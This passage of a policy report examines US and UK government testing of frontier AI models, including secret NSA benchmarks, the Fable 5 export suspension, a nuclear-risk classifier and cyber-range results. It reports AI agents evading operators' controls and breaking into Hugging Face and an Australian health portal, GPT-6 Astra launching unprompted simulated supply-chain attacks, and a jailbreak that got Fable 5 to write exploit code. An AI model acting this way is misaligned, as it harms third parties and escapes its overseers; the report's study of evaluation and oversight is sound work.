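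Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's part in testing but asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". One of his examples was that CAISI had published security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and so helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. If an intelligence agency found the same weaknesses and classified them, it could protect its own networks, but a hospital might go on using the faulty model.

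The framework for EO 14409 has been just as hard to see. The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official said talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

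Some companies had read the framework by then. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that these were the big companies and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for it to be published. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued federal agencies, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The government answered the group's records request with 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, obtained the pages from the group and judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

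As far as outsiders can tell, the White House had not published the rest by early December, and CAISI had not resumed publishing reports. On 8 November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described a centre that had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently arranged for CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think the centre might gain influence and money. The framework was finished in August, so the reason officials reportedly gave for the pause in publication no longer applies, unless they count the later talks with companies as part of carrying out the order.

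The government no longer tells the public what its own tests found, but it still advises companies on how to respond when a test goes wrong. After being renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISI issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices cover AI agents that get around their operators' controls without being told to, as OpenAI's did in July.

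### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A demanding cyber test might use an unpatched flaw that the NSA has found in common software, and anyone who read the question would learn about the flaw. Secrecy also makes scores more reliable, because a model that has seen the questions in training will score better than it should. Max Fenkell of the AI company Scale said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

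Scores can also help attackers. A ransomware gang could use them to find which model is best at breaking into hospital networks and which has the weakest safeguards. But the gang can find out much of this itself once the models are on sale, so the argument for hiding scores is much stronger before release than after. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often follow a similar rule, telling the maker first and publishing when there is a fix.

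The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot correct mistakes, such as the ExploitGym tasks that apparently could not be solved as instructed. Suppose a classified test had 100 tasks, 35 of them impossible, and a model had to solve 70 to count as a covered frontier model. A model that solved all the other 65 would fall short, however good it was at hacking. The NSA would tell its developer that it was not covered, and the government would not ask for early access to it.

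An outside researcher with the list of tasks might notice a flaw in the test within a week, but inside the government, the people best placed to notice it are the ones who built the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. The director has to consult other officials, but nobody has the separate job of checking whether the test measures what it should.

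Secrecy also affects companies unequally. A large developer that has read the framework can plan a release around it, but a small team about to publish an open-weight model may not know whether the NSA would want to see the model. The small team has more need to know, because it cannot recall the model once people have downloaded it.

The choice of trusted partners raises a similar problem. If a bank gets a covered model a month before its rivals, it can repair its software sooner, and its customers may notice. Because there are no public criteria, a bank that is left out cannot tell whether officials considered it insecure or preferred someone else.

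Officials could publish a good deal about their tests without revealing the questions. DualChem, a benchmark from Scale and CAISI, has 600 questions on chemistry that has both beneficial and harmful uses. The questions are withheld so that models cannot learn them, but Scale has described the overall results for about 30 frontier models. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67 percent. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. That last result is mildly useful to a would-be poisoner, but more useful to everyone who has to decide whether the models' safeguards are good enough.

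A comparable account of the cyber test could give the number of tasks, the method for checking that they can be solved, a general description of the threshold and, after release, the names of the models that passed it, all without revealing an unfixed flaw.

### Would federally funded assessors help?

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to bring in outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which do long-term technical work for the government under special contracts. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, compares it to FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, because cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body,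 to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

The assessors would have some advantages. They already have secure buildings and staff who know both AI and computer security, so the government would not have to build a new institution. They do not depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial reason to want a particular model to fall above or below the threshold. They would probably also have found the 35 impossible tasks in the example above.

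Assessors from the centres Liu names would be much less independent of the Pentagon, because the centres work under Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. An assessor who told the NSA that its test was badly designed would be criticising part of the organisation that pays for the assessor's work. The report would presumably be classified as well, so if the NSA ignored the criticism, nobody outside the government would know.

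Using one of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories would reduce the first problem, because they are also federally funded centres but answer to a different cabinet secretary. A rule that any disagreement must go to the congressional intelligence committees would reduce the second, because their members can read classified reports and do not work for the president.

Time is another difficulty. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would need time and money but considers both manageable. She is probably right if the assessor checked only the benchmark, once or twice a year. If it also had to check each model's result, a ten-day check would take a third of the government's 30 days.

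Assessors of this kind would make the test more accurate, but the government would still have to publish something so that small developers can learn the rules and voters can judge whether it is doing its job.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for work on cyber defence. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

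Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The two sides agree on roughly what started the dispute. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the technique gave access to a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business'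 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The suspension considerably hindered defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems, but if this is right, it did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used one of the other models.

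Outsiders have no good way to judge between these accounts. The government has not published its evidence, and the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". But CAISI's public reports were on hold, so the public has only the company's account of what the government's testers concluded. In this case secrecy did not help the administration either, since it could have used a published evaluation to defend its decision if the evidence supported it.

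### Whether the government had the power

Commerce used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from a set of countries that includes Russia and China
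- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security

The first is an odd basis for an order that also covered a British accountant in Ohio. The larger difficulty is that using a model may not count as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is released to that person. People who use Fable 5 get answers to their questions but never see the file of numbers that makes up the model. Commerce itself said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release.

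Commerce could argue that answers are enough, because of the risk of distillation. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack is itself controlled information. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible", but he wrote that on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He also doubted that remote use is an export, and noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to such use. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never need to settle the question.

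Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to his letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the rest on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. His decision came 18 days after the suspension, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

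In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about new ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for official tests. The order concerned only access by foreigners, and it remained unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed about that.

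### The case for leaving it voluntary

Cooperation gives testers access and expertise that are hard to obtain by law. A company that wants a test to succeed will supply a model without safeguards and lend engineers who know its quirks, while a company under compulsion might supply only what the statute lists and dispute any further request. Voluntary arrangements are also quick to set up and change. Trump's officials had 60 days to design the framework, and Congress rarely writes a technical law that quickly.

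Requiring a licence would also slow every developer, including those whose models are harmless, but a short review need not take longer than the 30 days the government can already ask for.

The Congressional Research Service lists three ways in which a voluntary system could miss a dangerous model. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Compulsory testing would address only the first problem. A compulsory test of hacking ability would still miss a biological danger, and a compulsory 30-day review would be as hurried as a voluntary one.

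But the first gap is serious, because the companies that decline may be the ones that most need testing. Four careful developers could submit their models while a fifth, short of money and behind schedule, released a more dangerous one without telling anyone. The four would also have given the fifth a month's advantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* similarly complains that the company's pause in September came at "a real competitive cost" while it did not know what standards other laboratories were following. OpenAI has its own interest in a common standard, since it is large enough to help write one and proposes to base it on a measure it favours.

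The external auditors promised in the September accord do not close this gap, because AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access, as the Associated Press notes. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

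### How voluntary the system is in practice

Anthropic cooperated with testing before it released Fable 5, and says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department still imposed a licence requirement that took the model away from every customer. It did so under a different law from the one that governs testing. OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-5.6 the same month at the government's request.

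The White House has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government has tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a Politico report. A senior American official said that this was the policy for every new frontier model and that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

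A company can refuse such a request, but it has seen what happened to Fable 5 and knows that the government is a large customer. The British case also has a downside for safety, because UK AISI is one of the few bodies with the skill and access to catch a mistake in the NSA's test before release, and a delay could leave it no time to do so.

The present system therefore has some of the drawbacks of licensing without the protections that usually come with it. Officials can stop a release, but a developer cannot look up the standard beforehand or see the evidence, and has no designated body to appeal to. Anthropic, which lost the most from the June order, wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models under a law with a transparent and fair process. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress must set standards if the government is going to decide when models can be available.

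If the existing test became compulsory, it would need a published standard, written reasons that the developer's cleared staff could read, and a judge or panel able to examine the classified evidence and overrule the NSA within days. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can currently decline to take part, at some risk. If a law removed that choice and the benchmark stayed secret, the developer would be bound by a score it could not check.

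## Are governments able to test frontier models?

Governments can already detect serious hacking ability in a model, and they know far more about nuclear weapons than any company does. They are weaker at keeping their tests hard enough for new models and at turning results into decisions. The main civilian testing body in the United States also has a small budget and unstable leadership.

Testers need access to a model before its release, preferably with its safeguards off. They need expertise, money, computing power and enough time, and testing for some dangers also requires classified knowledge. Someone must also have the power to act on what the testers find.

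| | CAISI | NSA's AI Security Center | National Nuclear Security Administration | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary, under EO 14409 | Voluntary; partner of Anthropic since April 2024 | Voluntary; Washington has asked two developers to make it wait |
| Expertise | Small, highly regarded technical staff | Cyber specialists; staff numbers not public | Nuclear weapons scientists; number working on AI not public | More than three times CAISI's staff |
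| Money | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Not public | No separate public figure for AI testing | About $80–90 million a year |
| Classified knowledge | Through other agencies | Its own | Its own | Through links with British intelligence |
| Time before release | Not public | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No set period since NSM-25 ended | Depends on the developer |
| Power to act | None of its own | Its director decides which models are covered, but cannot block a release | None over developers | None of its own |

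The public cannot tell how well the NSA can test frontier models, and Congress may not know much more. The agency may be the strongest tester of the four, or it may have only a dozen people doing this work. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that EO 14409 relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as the classified benchmark.

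### Money, staff and leaders

CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the total closer to $15 million because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

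UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies just under $90 million if that funding includes the loan. At that ratio, with a little over three times the staff, UK AISI would have nearly twice as much to spend per employee.

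Salaries are a large part of the problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to join the government for limited "tours of duty". CAISI has still attracted some very good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

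A House bill to establish CAISI in law would give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he proposed that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer reports that a procedural rule capped the sum at $20 million. Even if the bill passed, CAISI would have about a quarter of its British counterpart's budget.

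CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its budget. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, then replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reports that a department official said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. If that is right, the administration rejected a qualified tester partly because he had worked for a company whose models he would have had to test. There is a reasonable case for excluding such people, since a tester should not favour a former employer, but doing so would rule out many of those who understand frontier models best.

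His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, and the news came out on 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman became acting director while keeping his main job as head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Raman had led NIST for less than three weeks.

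UK AISI also changed leadership in September 2025, when a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, so its findings can reach the head of government quickly.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's best-documented recent test was of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that it could download and run on rented chips without anyone's permission. It tested the model in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, about a month before officials told it to pause such reports.

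The testers used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They chose the set before they saw any results. Two of the benchmarks were not public, including PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. To check their setup, the testers also reproduced a score that DeepSeek had reported for one public science test.

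They then combined the results with a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with each of the five fields given equal weight. On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task.

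DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. The model was also fairly cheap to run. It cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, and the difference ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

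The eight-month gap fits Michael's estimate of six months to a year, but it might have been four months or twelve if CAISI had used a different mix of fields. The model did badly on PortBench, the hacking test and the abstract reasoning test. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests, though usually by only a couple of points. Hacking and abstract reasoning together make up two-fifths of the weight, even though each was measured by a single benchmark, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks. CAISI published margins of error for the models' scores but not for the eight-month gap.

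A good reply to this criticism is that every model scored at least 90 percent on the mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly separate them, and a real gap would show up on harder tests. The two private benchmarks are also the ones on which a model gains least from having seen the answers. But outsiders cannot check PortBench until CAISI publishes the full description it has promised. NIST has since announced another platform that will grade models on its own data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

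A more serious limitation is that the evaluation measured how far China was behind rather than how dangerous the model was. Only the hacking test is directly relevant to a catastrophe. The published results don't cover whether the model helps with biological weapons or stays within its instructions. They also leave out its safeguards, even though anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove them.

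The eight months could still help officials plan defences. If the gap holds and applies to hacking, a model with a dangerous ability that an American company keeps from the public in April may be free to download by December. Hospitals and water companies would have about eight months to secure their systems.

### The nuclear classifier

Scientists at the National Nuclear Security Administration have expertise that no company can hire or buy. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with them to find out whether its models might help someone build a nuclear weapon. Government staff tested Claude in a secure environment for a year. On 21 August 2025 the company announced that the partners had also built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with Claude into worrying and harmless ones (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

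Each partner had information it could not show the other. The government could not hand over weapons secrets, and Anthropic would not hand over its customers' conversations. They got round this in four steps:

1. Government experts wrote a list of warning signs that separate questions about weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list free of anything too secret for Anthropic's staff to see.
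2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. The company generated artificial questions, some worrying and some harmless, from examples the government had supplied. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop.
4. Government experts checked whether the classifier had labelled the questions correctly, and Anthropic used their comments to improve it.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the questions about weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 percent of its labels were right. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test questions were about weapons, which leaves perhaps 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags none of 80 harmless questions could still wrongly flag up to about 4 percent of a much larger set.

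Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter, because almost nobody who asks about nuclear physics is building a bomb. If 100 out of a million conversations on nuclear subjects were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Anthropic's classifier raised false alarms when the company used it on part of its real traffic. When news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second program, which reads flagged conversations together, classified them as discussion of current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This was a better test than artificial questions, but it is still a weak guide to how the classifier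 would perform against a weapons programme that spread its questions over 50 accounts.

Nearly all of these details come from Anthropic. The government experts checked the labels, but neither partner has published the test questions, and outsiders could hardly judge them without the experts' knowledge.

The method may be more valuable than the accuracy figure. The work took about 16 months from the start of the partnership to the announcement, far longer than a frontier model usually stays at the frontier. But the classifier reads conversations, so Anthropic can reuse it when it replaces the model. The company also offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has begun looking at a similar problem with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation,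 and wants to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

A classifier can't protect against an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, because no company sees the conversation.

### UK AISI's simulated network attack

UK AISI has been testing models' hacking ability since 2023. It began with questions and moved on to "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Real attackers have to combine many such steps, so the institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

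In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step of the test, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had known weaknesses, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access. That is still worrying, since a small clinic or a town's water company may have such a network.

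AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version is better, even though it finished twice as often.

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the results. The range is about 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes in 10 and about 26 to 88 percent for 6 in 10, so the two overlap a great deal.

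Fisher's exact test compares the two versions directly. Together they succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would split those successes 5 to 4 about 63 percent of the time, and 6 to 3 or more unevenly the other 37 percent (p ≈ 0.37). Statisticians usually require a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

There is other evidence that the newer version is better. It finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The research organisation Epoch AI judges that the earlier version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the newer one was much better at writing programs that exploit flaws. Some early comparisons did not show the difference because both models scored near the maximum.

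A government could decide whether to worry from the first 3 successes alone, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 83 percent. Even at 7 percent, the bottom of the range, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 97 percent. On a defended network, though, the first few failures might alert someone.

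Testers need more attempts to tell whether a new version is more dangerous or a new safeguard works. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 percent, they would need about 50 attempts with each version for a good chance of detecting the difference. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. At DeepSeek's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, 100 attempts would cost at most about $35,000. With a model thirty times as expensive, they would cost about $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual appropriation. A developer can waive the charge, as Anthropic in effect did when it promised computing power for official tests, but the testers then depend on the company they are testing.

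### Tests that wear out

UK AISI's shorter tasks are becoming less useful as tests even faster. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates how long a task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done better than either trend predicted.

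The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI can still compare models only because it limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a figure. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do.

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. A test set whose longest tasks take a person 12 hours would then need tasks of about 70 hours a year later to keep the same headroom. Someone has to write those tasks, and ideally a skilled hacker would also attempt them to measure how long they take a person, spending nearly two working weeks on each attempt. Good tests become more expensive as models improve, so CAISI's flat budget buys less testing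 each year.

UK AISI is building harder networks with active defenders. It has also started to measure what models do without being asked. In September 2026 it reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with the company's hacking filters switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its instructions by tampering with software that other people would install, known as a supply-chain attack. It did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

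Nobody had told the model to carry out that attack, so the result is evidence about loss of control as well as hacking ability. The test was a simulation with the filters off, so it does not show how often the public version would behave this way.

### From a test result to a decision

CAISI tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it off the market in June 2026, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, Wiles and Bessent, in which CAISI's evaluation seems to have had little influence. Nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

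UK AISI has no regulatory power either, yet it appears to have more influence than CAISI. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which can pass warnings to British businesses. Developers also seem to use its findings. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only suggestive, because a company might keep CAISI's findings confidential or the two bodies might have looked for different things.

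Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, according to Transformer. They see a conflict between safety testing and the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth. The Energy Department would be the most natural choice, since it has weapons scientists and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The Defense Department would have a worse conflict than Commerce, because it is in a hurry to buy the models CAISI would be testing.

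A draft House bill would give CAISI the power to license auditors. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISI, which has few staff, could then raise the standard of testing without doing every test itself.

### What NSPM-11 was supposed to add

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered standard testing methods, a place to run tests and a reserve of outside experts, which would all help with these weaknesses. The deadlines were 3 September and 3 October 2026. It is unclear whether the agencies delivered any of these on time, and the White House text is loose enough that they could have met the deadlines by delivering very little.

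The president's science and budget officials were in charge of a plan for computing power, due by 3 September, that had to include "the establishment of an AI test range for national security use cases", if Congress provided the money. A paragraph with no site or budget might have been enough. A real range could be very useful, because the NSA could build a copy of a defended power company's network there and see whether a model got through.

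The NSA's director, acting for Hegseth, and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit the testing methods to Kratsios and Cairncross for review. The reviewers may publish the methods "where appropriate", so the agencies may have met the deadline even if nothing has been published. Common methods would help an official at the Energy Department understand a score from the NSA. But the methods, like most of the memorandum, may cover only the systems that the agencies themselves use.

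The reserve of experts had the same deadline and the weakest wording. The government's personnel office, which Kupor directs, only had to "initiate efforts" to establish it, and could arguably comply by holding a single planning meeting. The memorandum also does not mention the security clearances that university researchers would need to see a classified test. If the reserve worked, it could supply the kind of people Kratsios wants for his tours of duty, but CAISI might have to compete for them with the much larger NSA and Pentagon.

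### How governments learn of incidents

Testers cannot foresee everything a model will later do, so a government also needs to hear quickly when something goes wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach on 10 September, at least 72 days later.

Those dates do not show who was slow, because a government can react only after someone notices an intrusion, traces it to an AI system and tells the right official. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first. In the Australian case, OpenAI might have known about the breach for weeks before disclosing it, or it might have discovered it only in September while searching old records.

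The remedy depends on which of these happened. Under many reporting rules, the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident. If OpenAI had known since June, a rule requiring a report within three days would have saved the Australians more than two months. If it found out on 8 September, that rule would have saved them no time, and a useful rule would instead have required developers to keep complete records of what their agents do on the internet and search them every few days.

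A ten-week delay can do a lot of harm even if the agents took nothing. The weakness they used may stay open, and a criminal may find it. Many computer systems also delete their access records after a set time, so investigators who arrive late may not know which files an intruder opened.

Australia also depends on decisions made in other countries. If an agent from an American company breaks into a hospital in Melbourne, a report to Michael's planned early-warning system helps Australia only if someone in Washington forwards it. UK AISI and CAISI have already agreed to share research and work together on testing. A similar agreement on incidents could name an office in each country that must receive a report the same day.

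Elected officials also rely on what AI companies disclose about themselves. At the July hearing of the House committee that oversees CAISI, Obernolte argued for a larger CAISI budget by citing the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed only that week.

The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire could find such cases sooner if they are allowed to read the agents' records. But each auditor will work for the company it audits. Unless a contract or law lets the auditor inform affected governments, a government like Australia's will still learn of a case only when the company decides to report it.

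## Does concern about AI catastrophe cross party lines?

A law requiring developers to report incidents like the Australian one, or giving CAISI a budget as large as UK AISI's, would almost certainly need votes from both parties in Congress. Politicians and journalists often call AI safety a bipartisan cause. They may mean that both parties worry about it, vote for the same bills or favour the same remedies, and any one of these can be true without the others.

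By early December 2026, worry about AI was common in both parties in Congress and several votes had been lopsided, but Congress had not agreed on a remedy for the dangers of American models. A Republican senator from a farming state and a Democrat from a big city may both fear that an AI agent could shut down a power grid. Both may also vote against a bill that stops states from regulating AI, the Republican to save a law on child safety and the Democrat to save one on frontier models. They agree on a remedy only if they would vote for the same law, with the same agency in charge and the same penalties.

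### What voters say

In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In an October survey, 66 percent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes the support as bipartisan.

These national totals can hide a gap between the parties. If half the public were Democrats and half Republicans, support of 78 percent among Democrats and 50 percent among Republicans would also give a total of 64 percent. The question about speed also doesn't separate concern about catastrophe from other worries, because someone who fears losing a job to AI would give the same answer as someone who fears an engineered epidemic.

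Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) reports that about six in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, support limits on building new data centres. In November voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll cannot distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of superintelligence. The Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the election result mainly to high prices, the Iran war and concern about corruption. Politicians who read the result as a demand for protection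 from AI catastrophe may be engaging in wishful thinking.

### The factions and their allies

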